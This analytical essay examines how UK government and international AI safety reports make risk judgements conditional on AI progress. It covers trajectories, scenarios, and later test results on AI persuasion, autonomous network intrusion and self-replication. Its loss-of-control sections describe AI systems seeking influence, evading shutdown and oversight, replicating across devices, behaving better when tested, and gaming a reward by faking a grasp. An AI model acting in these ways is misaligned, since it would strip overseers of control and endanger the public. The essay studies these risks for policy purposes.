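# How government and international AI risk reports make their judgements depend on future AI progress

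## The reports and the form of their risk judgements

Since 2023 the UK government and an international group of experts have published a series of reports on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The reports cover harms that already occur, such as fraud and biased decisions, and graver ones that have not happened, such as humans losing control of AI systems. For the graver harms, the reports mostly describe what could happen if AI abilities keep growing. They outline several paths that the growth could take (capability trajectories) but give no overall probability of catastrophe. Officials use the reports for planning, so it matters exactly what these conditional judgements claim.

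### The documents and their authors

The series begins with the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, on 25 October and later described it as an initial step towards a shared understanding of the risks. Eight outside experts commented on the draft. According to its disclaimer, the paper represents neither a government policy position nor the views of those experts.

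Two companion papers came out with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One drew on intelligence assessments and looked ahead only to 2025. The other, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, came from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. More than 50 experts contributed to this second paper, and the first line under its title is "Not a statement of government policy".

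*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), also from the Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios for 2030. The office developed them for the Bletchley summit, and the cover is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish the document until April 2025, when its evidence was well over a year old.

The international reports also began at Bletchley, where the countries present agreed on 2 November 2023 to support an independent report on the state of the science, as the chair announced in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver it, with a secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page. The report was modelled on those of the UN climate panel, according to *Launch of the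 First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim results from 75 experts to the Seoul summit in May 2024. The full version, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. Its 96 contributors included an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The field moved too fast for annual reports, so the team added short updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025. The second followed in November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

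Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second full edition for the AI Impact Summit in India. They narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They drew on new OECD scenarios by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, and both documents came out in early February. The Government Office for Science published the latest in the series, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026 with the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the UK's technology department. It revises the first UK set of scenarios. A separate UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, released a preliminary report in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

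The international reports have broader disclaimers than the British papers. Under the 2024 and 2025 wording, the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government, although the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The 2026 wording softens this to "does not necessarily represent". Hobbs and colleagues likewise ask readers not to report their paper as the official view of the OECD or its members. None of the risk judgements is any government's official position. For the 2024 and 2025 reports, it is hard to name even one person who holds all of them. That would make it awkward to publish a probability, because a probability of this kind is normally somebody's degree of belief.

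The documents also share people and material. Bengio was one of the eight reviewers of the British discussion paper, and three of the others (Paul Christiano, John McDermid and Arvind Narayanan) became senior advisers to his interim report. Hobbs and colleagues thank Bengio and his writing team for their input, and the 2026 edition then uses the OECD scenarios. The Government Office for Science cites the 2026 edition. Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had worked independently.

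### Terms

The international reports deal with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes chatbots that run on large language models but excludes AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go. The 2023 UK papers use the term "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. Those models change over time, so the same sentence about frontier AI refers to quite different systems in 2023 and in 2026.

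A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating point operations (FLOP).

Scaling means improving models by using more training compute and data. Developers have relied on it because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, models have become predictably more capable as parameters, data and compute have grown. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, but they are regularities in past data and are not guaranteed to hold for larger models. The UK government noted that scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, and that progress on a particular real-world problem is much harder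 to predict. Someone who knows how much compute will go into next year's model still does not know whether it will be able to find flaws in banking software, for example.

Inference is the use of a model after training. Inference scaling lets a trained model use more computation on each problem, for instance by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. The model gets better at hard problems without retraining, but each use costs more. Inference scaling complicates any judgement that uses training compute as its measure, because abilities can grow while training compute stays the same.

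Bengio defines loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The second condition excludes a system that misbehaves until its operators switch it off.

### What a conditional judgement leaves open

A risk judgement can take the form "if progress continues, X could happen", where X is a definite event, such as a loss of control before the end of 2030. A passage of this type in the British discussion paper opens "if rapid AI progress continues". A writer who uses this form asserts that X is possible if progress continues, but leaves open how likely progress is to continue and how likely X would be if it did. The word "could" fits a chance of one in two as well as one in ten thousand.

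"X has a probability of p" is a much stronger claim than "X could happen". To make it, an author has to judge how likely each trajectory of AI progress is, including stagnation, and how likely X is on each one. Readers can then compare the result with the probability of a pandemic or a dam failure. Bengio defines risk in the 2025 glossary as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. By that definition, a "could" sentence describes a risk only in part, because it gives no probability.

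A sentence of the form "if progress continues, X could happen" is also hard to prove wrong. If progress stalls, the claim goes untested, and if progress continues but X doesn't happen, its author can still reply that X might have. An observer can, however, check whether the condition has been met. Once progress has continued for some years, it has been met for those years, and whatever the author believed about that case becomes the relevant belief.

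Between the two sentences lies a third: "if progress continues, X has a probability of q". This is a conditional probability, and the law of total probability connects it to the overall figure:

P(catastrophe) = Σ over trajectories of P(catastrophe given trajectory) × P(trajectory)

The formula multiplies the chance of catastrophe on each trajectory by the chance of that trajectory, then adds up the products. "Catastrophe" has to mean one event with a fixed deadline. The trajectories must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. Some scenarios don't meet these requirements. For example, the Government Office for Science warns that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will mix elements of them or pass from one to another. To use them in the formula, one would first have to sort futures into separate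 categories, for instance by the rate of progress alone.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two readers agree that the chance of some catastrophe is 0.1% if AI progress slows, 1% if it continues at its present rate and 10% if it accelerates. They disagree only about how likely each of these is. Reader A gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, while Reader B gives them 10%, 40% and 50%.

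| Trajectory | Chance of catastrophe on it | A's weight | A's product | B's weight | B's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Continued | 1% | 40% | 0.40% | 40% | 0.40% |
| Accelerated | 10% | 10% | 1.00% | 50% | 5.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 1.45% | 100% | 5.41% |

B's total is nearly four times A's, although they agree on how dangerous AI would be on each trajectory and disagree only about how fast the technology will progress. The accelerated case makes up most of both totals. It accounts for about 70% of A's, even though A thinks it is the least likely of the three.

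Without the weights, a reader can only place the total between 0.1% and 10%, a hundredfold range, because it is a weighted average of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The total reaches either end only if the reader is certain of a single trajectory. Even partial information about the weights narrows the range. If a reader judges only that acceleration has at least a 10% chance, the total must be at least 1.09%, the result if the slow case gets all the remaining weight.

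The example also shows how news about capabilities can change a risk estimate. If A becomes convinced that progress is accelerating, A's total rises from 1.45% towards 10% without any new finding about whether AI systems are dangerous. The whole rise comes from the weights, which the reports leave to their readers.

### Three kinds of condition

"If progress continues" can mean that companies keep spending more, or that models keep gaining abilities. But spending may rise while abilities level off, or a better method may produce a jump in abilities on the same budget. Readers need to know what a report assumes will continue before they can compare it with later events.

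Some judgements depend on inputs, meaning compute, data and money. In the UK government's Annex A, the Government Office for Science judged in 2023 that frontier models would almost certainly become more capable over the next few years, provided that developers still had the data, compute, funding and skills. Inputs are comparatively easy to track, since companies announce investments and outsiders can estimate compute. But to reach a conclusion about harm, an author still has to infer abilities from inputs, a step for which scaling laws are unreliable guides, and then infer harm from abilities.

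Other judgements are based on the capabilities that models reach. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that as capabilities advance, risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control could emerge. Judgements of this form apply equally whether the capabilities come from larger training runs or from inference scaling. However, they require measuring what models can do, and tests of that are less exact than a count of operations.

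The third kind of condition is what governments and developers do, and it is the only kind that the reports' intended readers can change. Bengio attributed many of the disagreements among experts to different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work, and how fast capabilities will advance. Two experts can therefore agree on how fast AI will progress and still disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

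Both sets of British scenarios deliberately leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test a policy by adding it. The Government Office for Science calls this convention "policy off". In the first set, the office conceded that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Any bad outcome in those scenarios therefore depends on the government doing less than the office expected.

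## The UK discussion paper of October 2023

In a discussion paper published a week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government argued for more research into AI risk. It first forecast how frontier AI would develop over the next several years, then described the harms that might follow. GPT-4 was then among the most capable models. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal, often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. Most of the paper's discussion of catastrophe therefore concerns systems that nobody had built, and it depends on the government's forecast of how AI would progress beyond GPT-4.

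### The forecast

The forecast starts from trends in compute, algorithms and data. Over the previous decade, training compute had grown 55 million-fold, or nearly sixfold a year on average, from experiments that cost a single researcher a few pounds to training runs that cost companies many millions. Better algorithms roughly halved the compute required for a given result each year, a reduction of about a thousandfold over ten years. Training data grew by more than 50% a year. Compute grew mostly because developers spent more money, and secondarily because hardware improved, so the largest of these trends was also the most likely to slow if investors became less willing to fund it.

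Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it on better data or connecting it to a web browser. The UK government noted that this costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, so many people outside the leading companies can do it. Models could therefore keep improving for a while even if training runs stopped getting bigger.

The government held that a model's average score across many tasks rises fairly predictably with scale, but that nobody can reliably predict which abilities the next model will gain. These views are compatible. Suppose a test contains 200 tasks, and models pass each one only above some size that researchers discover afterwards. As models grow, they pass a few more tasks at every stage, so the average climbs smoothly even though researchers cannot tell in advance which tasks those will be. The government also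 cited starker cases, in which models showed no improvement at a task up to a certain scale and then improved suddenly.

Researchers dispute what those jumps mean. Schaeffer and colleagues asked in the title of a 2023 paper, which the government cited, whether they are a mirage. The jumps can come partly from how tasks are scored. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 11% of the time, assuming that errors at different steps are independent. At 95% a step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a leap when only finished tasks are counted, and an evaluator who scored each step might have seen the leap coming. The leap still matters for risks such as cyberattacks, because an attack that fails at the ninth step has still failed.

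The UK government concluded from these trends that rapid progress was likely to continue for several years. Its main reason was that progress came from several sources, so a limit on any one of them was unlikely to stop progress altogether. This is a good argument that progress will continue, but a weaker one that it will stay rapid, because compute had grown much more than any other source and its growth depended mostly on money.

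The government thought that sustaining the same growth in compute and data past 2030 would probably require new approaches. Developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on compute for a single training run, and find good data beyond what is readily available on the internet. According to a footnote, the compute for GPT-4 reportedly cost $50 million and spending was tripling every year, so one run would cost $150 billion after another seven years. (Tripling $50 million seven times gives about $109 billion, which does not change the conclusion.) The government added that more efficient algorithms might prevent compute from holding back progress.

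The paper also gives a reason why the forecast might be too slow. AI systems were already helping researchers to create training data, write code and improve the design of models. People still did most AI research, but if future systems automated more of it, progress might accelerate significantly and leave less time to prepare. The government gave no rate or date for this and did not build it into the main forecast. It matters a good deal for the risk judgements, because it could bring about the accelerated trajectory, where much of the overall danger may lie. The Government Office for Science set out alternative futures of this sort in the companion Annex A, not in the discussion paper itself.

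### Odds of human-level AI

The discussion paper then moves from better models to highly autonomous agents that perform most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. Several leading companies were explicitly trying to build such agents and believed they might succeed within the decade. Companies have an interest in that belief, so it is useful that the UK government also cited three surveys of published machine-learning researchers, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a chance of more than 10% by 2035. Some forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research inputs also gave a chance above 10%.

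Of the researchers approached, 20% replied to the first two surveys and 17% to the third, which critics attacked partly for its low response rate. The first two teams checked whether the respondents were unrepresentative and found no significant bias, but they could only compare characteristics they had measured. Researchers who find the question silly may be less likely to answer it, and comparing job titles or citation counts wouldn't reveal that.

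The government contrasted these figures with its impression that many, if not most, other researchers did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years. It also noted that earlier predictions of imminent breakthroughs had often failed. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 15% does not expect it by then. An official who hears only that the researcher does not expect it could easily conclude that the chance is negligible.

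The 10% figure concerns only the arrival of human-level AI. The UK government gave no figure for how likely such systems would be to cause a catastrophe, or for the overall chance of a catastrophe.

### The chain of conditions for loss of control

The UK government described two ways in which humans could lose control of AI. In the first, organisations hand over control of decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper than human staff or at least as good, and competition pushes others to follow. Once production depends on those systems, removing them becomes costly and risky. Society may then gradually change for the worse, although no developer intended this. The government compared this to climate change, which many people can see developing but still find hard to stop.

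This first route starts from what organisations already do. The government's examples were recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients in the US. An operator can still turn these algorithms off, so neither example is a loss of control, but both show that people keep using systems with known faults when the systems are cheap or convenient enough.

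In the second route, AI systems act to increase their own influence and reduce human control. The government held that a system would need both the disposition to take such actions and the capability to succeed at them "in the face of countermeasures". The paper gives several further conditions, which the table lists in order with the grounds and doubts the government recorded for each.

| Condition | Grounds | Recorded doubt |
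|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress continues | Growth in compute, data and algorithms | Today's limitations may be permanent in some applications |
| Developers build agents that outperform human experts | Companies are trying; surveys give over 10% for human-level AI by 2035 | Many researchers do not expect human-level AI within twenty years |
| An agent has the disposition to reduce human control | Bad actors may instruct it to, or training may give it unintended goals | People may be unable to judge how plausible such scenarios are |
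| Its capabilities are enough to overcome countermeasures | Early signs in manipulation, cyber offence and replication | Such capabilities may never develop; agents may be easy to control |
| It gains, or people give it, control of important systems | Organisations have commercial reasons to delegate | The risk remains hypothetical and hotly disputed |

Doubts about the first two conditions rest on the weaknesses of 2023 models. These models did worse on questions reworded to differ from their training data, and they often solved complex problems with crude rules that would fail on similar problems. They also lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. Some researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on memorisation, in which case more scaling might produce broader knowledge without the general reasoning that a capable agent needs. The UK government left this question open.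 It suggested possible remedies for most of the weaknesses, such as long-term memory and software that helps an agent correct its own mistakes, but did not predict that they would work.

The case for the third condition, disposition, is partly experimental and partly theoretical. In one experiment that the government cited, researchers trained an AI system to grasp a ball by having people judge its attempts on camera. Because this training rewarded the appearance of success, the system learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, which made it look as though it had grasped the ball. The theoretical argument is that an advanced system, whatever unintended goal it had, could often achieve that goal more easily if people were unable to interfere. A system that consistently acted to advance its goals might then resist control without being instructed to. The experiment supports the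 claim that training can go wrong in unexpected ways, but it is much weaker evidence that a system would seek power, a claim that depends on the theoretical argument.

A bad actor could create the disposition more directly by giving a system a goal such as self-preservation. This version of the argument assumes only that someone with a motive has a capable model, and it does not depend on a theory of how training affects goals.

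Here the government recorded an objection from *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an essay by Emily Bender and a co-author. It summarised the objection as scepticism that anyone can assess how plausible such hypothetical scenarios are. Someone who holds this view would refuse to assign the third condition any probability, high or low, and would focus on present harms. At the other extreme, the computer scientist Stuart Russell regards loss of control as the default result of the current path of AI development. More evidence about the speed of progress would do little to settle this disagreement, since both sides could accept the same forecast.

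The fourth condition depends on how capable a model is relative to the countermeasures against it. A model that can break into today's company networks may fail against better-defended ones, and defenders can use AI too. The government reported the view that general-purpose agents would be easy to control even if someone built them. It gave little of the reasoning behind this view or the other sceptical ones, and mostly introduced them with phrases such as "some argue".

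The length of the chain tends to favour the sceptics. If each of the five conditions had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But the conditions make one another more likely, because more capable agents are also more attractive to organisations that want to delegate decisions. People could also lose control by the first route without any system being disposed to take control, so a sceptic who is sure that the third condition will fail has addressed only one of the two routes.

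### Misuse needs fewer conditions

The UK government wrote far more confidently about misuse, meaning deliberate harm by people who use AI as a tool, than anywhere in its pages on loss of control. It wrote that frontier AI "will almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, a judgement it took from the intelligence-based companion paper. It also wrote that AI is likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse, and that future developments "will" increase the speed and scale of attacks.

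The argument has fewer steps because a human attacker supplies the disposition to cause harm. A fraudster can use a chatbot to write convincing emails before anyone builds an agent that outperforms experts or puts one in charge of a bank. Criminals had already begun using chatbots, with users of underground forums claiming that ChatGPT was helping them recreate malicious software in different programming languages. The remaining assumption, that models will become somewhat more useful than they were in 2023, is the best-supported part of the forecast. In 2023, models often gave attackers wrong or unhelpful answers.

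The judgements about misuse still depend on conditions, and the government was least sure about biological and chemical weapons. Models could give tailored instructions for laboratory work, but no study had yet compared them properly with an ordinary web search, so it was unclear how much they added. Practical obstacles to novel laboratory work also remained significant. On cyberattacks, the government could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end, although it thought that defence might lag in the short term. It was confident that attackers would become more capable, but how much additional harm this causes depends on what defenders do.

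Disinformation falls between these cases. Cheap, realistic false content was already circulating. The government also suggested that AI systems might learn from millions of interactions to influence people better than humans can. That suggestion was speculative in 2023.

### Research "regardless of likelihood"

The UK government reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others considered it a real possibility and thought it could be permanent and catastrophic. It did not try to decide between these views, but concluded that the risks required further research "regardless of likelihood".

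The phrase claims too much if taken literally. Research costs money, and nobody would fund research into a danger that had no chance of occurring. The government needed only a weaker premise, that the chance was high enough, given the possible damage, to justify a research budget. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both accept that, but they would probably disagree about a more expensive measure, such as halting the development of new models. The paper's evidence is therefore enough to support its recommendation, but only because the recommendation is cheap. The arguments for and against leaving out a probability also apply to later reports.

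In the introduction, the government also described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. It said that it discussed the other risks to prompt action against them. By this account, even the discussion of loss of control is meant to support wider adoption of AI, which may help explain why the government presented that argument so cautiously.

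### Later evidence on the three early signs

The UK government used the phrase "if rapid AI progress continues" when discussing abilities that models already had in basic form. It judged that these abilities were not yet strong enough to pose a significant risk. It listed early signs of three of them: manipulation, cyber offence, and autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a system copies itself and survives on computer networks without human help.

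Progress did continue. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, bringing together two years of its tests, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour in late 2023, and more than 40% by the middle of 2025. So the condition held for the first two years, and the 2026 results on the three listed abilities show that it held for a third.

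#### Manipulation

The evidence available in 2023 was at best suggestive, and did not show that a model could out-argue a skilled human. A companion chatbot had quickly gained users' trust, models tended to echo their users' views, and people who wrote with the help of a model that favoured one opinion moved towards that opinion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics as a group, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more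 than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it by a further 4.6 points. Professional fundraisers did slightly worse than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second to write, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

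The experiments found what the government had speculated, at least for written conversation between strangers. But the effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Fading matters less for a single decision, such as whether an engineer grants a system access to a server. However, the participants had nothing to protect, and a trained employee with a security procedure to follow is likely to be harder to persuade than a paid volunteer with an opinion on public policy.

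#### Cyber offence

In 2023 the government thought that future agents might be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. AISI found that models at that time could rarely complete even tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience. By 2025 the best models completed half of those tasks, and one had completed some tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. The best models still did badly at long attacks in which each stage depends on the one before.

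Models overcame that weakness within another year. AISI tests for it with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a range simulating a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that a newer version then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same range, and in 3 of 10 on a second range that no model had solved before.

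AISI then built a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counted 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unbroken for much longer.

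The conditional of 2023 has come true for the ability itself. Progress continued, and models went from basic hacking skills to being able to take over a well-secured network. The evidence on countermeasures is less complete, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them more initial access than planned, and no human defenders were fighting back. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds a test on real software and hardware from a security company. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". Some defences therefore still held against GPT-6 Astra, but weaker ones fell so quickly that it would be unwise to rely on this for long.

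#### Autonomous replication

The government wrote that no AI system could replicate autonomously in 2023, although agents could do some of the relevant tasks. To replicate, a system would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its parameters to new machines, start running there and avoid removal. AISI tests such steps separately in simplified form. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. These two models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and keeping access to the new machines. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

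In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The researchers expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. These models could then spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. The copies might take days to double in number, but there would be no central point that anyone could shut off. This bears directly on loss of control, which the international reports define as requiring that people have no clear way to regain control.

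The tests were easier than the task would be in practice because the researchers had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). A review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative. That evidence comes from two 2025 studies with conflicting results, and neither shows a system replicating for a sustained period against realistic obstacles. The newer Anthropic result narrows the gap between doing the separate steps and doing all of them in sequence, but it does not show that a model could get past security measures and escape detection along the way.

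#### Disposition and control of important systems

These results concern the first condition in the chain, continued progress, and the capability half of the fourth. They are strong evidence against the view, which the UK government reported in 2023, that such abilities would probably never develop. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would use these abilities against people without being told to, because Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade and AISI gave them a network to attack. None of the tests put a model in charge of a military or financial system, so the fifth condition depends on decisions that organisations have yet to make.

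Evidence about whether models are disposed to resist control has to come from watching what they do when nobody has asked them to resist it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But those tests covered models released up to October 2025, so they included none of the models that broke into the harder networks in 2026.

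## The UK Government Office for Science scenarios for 2030

The October 2023 discussion paper contains one main forecast of AI progress. In its companion paper, Annex A, the Government Office for Science sketched five futures for 2030, which it later described at length in *AI 2030 Scenarios*. Annex A also contains two general judgements, about how capable AI would become and whether it could threaten human existence.

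### Capability growth, with a proviso

The office thought it "almost certain" that frontier models would improve if developers kept their data, compute, funding and skills. This is a modest forecast, because even a small improvement would fulfil it. The office did not know which abilities would come or when, although it expected the leading companies to train their next models with about ten times as much compute.

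The office also judged that scaling up existing systems would probably falter only if at least one of four things happened: compute became scarce even for the leading companies, scaling laws levelled off, high-quality training data ran out, or people adopted AI more slowly than expected. A shortage of compute or data would mean the proviso was not met, and slow adoption could have the same effect by discouraging investors. But if scaling laws levelled off, developers could have everything the proviso requires and still make little progress. The office was therefore also assuming that more inputs would keep producing more ability.

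The experts it consulted disagreed about that assumption when discussing the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. Some thought more compute, data and money would keep producing the necessary breakthroughs with the existing architecture (the basic design of the neural network). Others thought scaling was bound to reach its limits, and that developers would need better architectures, algorithms and hardware just to maintain the pace of progress. Some held views in between. The experts' estimates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive.

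Both groups were partly right. The Government Office for Science reported in its 2026 edition that until mid-2024 most progress came from using more data and compute in initial training. Since then, the largest gains have come from later training, including methods that teach a model to reason before it answers. Frontier systems still use the architecture of 2023, as the first group expected, but developers needed new training methods to maintain the pace of progress.

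The proviso has held so far. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Annex A cites an estimate that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026. In the 2026 edition, the office wrote that public human-written text might run out before 2030, but that images, synthetic data and practice environments for AI might be enough to replace it until 2030.

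### An existential threat that the office could not rule out

In Annex A, the UK government wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from highly capable future systems if they were inadequately controlled or misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their operators did not intend. It added that many experts considered the risk very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to come about. As with a "could" sentence, readers can learn very little about the size of the risk from the phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out". Ruling out the threat in 2023 would have required evidence about systems that nobody had built.

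The conditions attached to the statement are more informative. According to the summary of Annex A, AI systems would have to outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control of critical systems and be able to avoid being switched off. The main text describes three ways in which a catastrophe might happen:

- A misaligned system that can improve itself and act in the physical world pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and they cannot correct it or turn it off.
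- One company gains such a lead that its model controls several key systems or underlies the models that do, and these then fail in unexpected ways.
- People hand over more and more control of critical systems until they depend irreversibly on AI they do not fully understand.

The office treated the ability to avoid shutdown as a requirement only for the misaligned system. People who depend irreversibly on AI might still be able to shut it down, but doing so might cause them too much harm. Someone who read only the summary would therefore overestimate what the danger requires.

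The experts also named abilities that would make an existential threat more likely: autonomy, evading human oversight (for instance by self-replication), cooperation with other capable AI systems, self-improvement and situational awareness. A model with situational awareness might recognise a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use. Experts disagreed about whether such abilities could arise only by design or might emerge unplanned during training. The office noted that prohibiting certain features, the usual way of regulating a new technology, works less well if those features can emerge without anyone designing them.

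### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science built the 2023 scenarios through workshops and several rounds of review with more than 70 experts. It began with 27 uncertainties, such as chip supply and the level of global conflict, and grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

For each of five uncertainties, the office defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations. At the low end of capability, systems improve gradually and only respond to requests, under human oversight. At the high end, an early AGI sets its own goals, acts without human input and improves itself.

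The office then checked each pair of outcomes and discarded combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still vary in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. The office turned these into detailed narratives, replacing the simple extremes with scores from 1 to 5.

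| Scenario (2023) | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Wild West | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

A high access score means that many people can obtain and adapt the leading systems, and a high safety score means that the systems are safer.

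In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers, who publish their work for anyone to use and modify, surprise the world with highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, big technology firms sell narrower systems that do what their operators expect but put many people out of work and provoke a public backlash. In AI Wild West, there are many moderately capable systems from many countries, and criminals use them for fraud and voice cloning on a scale that overwhelms the authorities. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a large company launches what seems to be AGI. In AI Disappoints, progress is slower than investors hoped, and most people are indifferent to the technology.

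The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the selection does not show how likely each one is. Two of the five scenarios have the highest capability score, but this does not mean that the experts saw a 40% chance of such capability. The selection also includes some less natural combinations. In the workshops, experts thought that low capability went best with open access, since smaller developers would catch up if the leaders stalled, but AI Disappoints combines the lowest capability with the most restricted access.

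### Two scenarios with the same capability

Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge both score 5 on capability, but they score 1 and 4 on safety.

The agents in Unpredictable Advanced AI are available to everyone and have few safeguards. They hijack other people's data and computing power to finish their tasks. Attacks on infrastructure and public services become more frequent and severe, and by 2030 intelligence services discover that terrorist groups are using the agents to develop biological weapons.

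In Knife Edge, only paying customers can use the new system, and its safeguards have worked so far. AI has made businesses more productive, and some have shortened the working week. Most people are happy to use it as a personal assistant.

An official who knew only that AI would reach level 5 by 2030 could not tell which of these scenarios to prepare for, because the harm depends heavily on who has the technology, what safeguards it has and how people use it. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety, because the scenarios also differ by four points on access and three on use. Open access probably accounts for much of the low safety score, since developers cannot control how others use a model after releasing its parameters.

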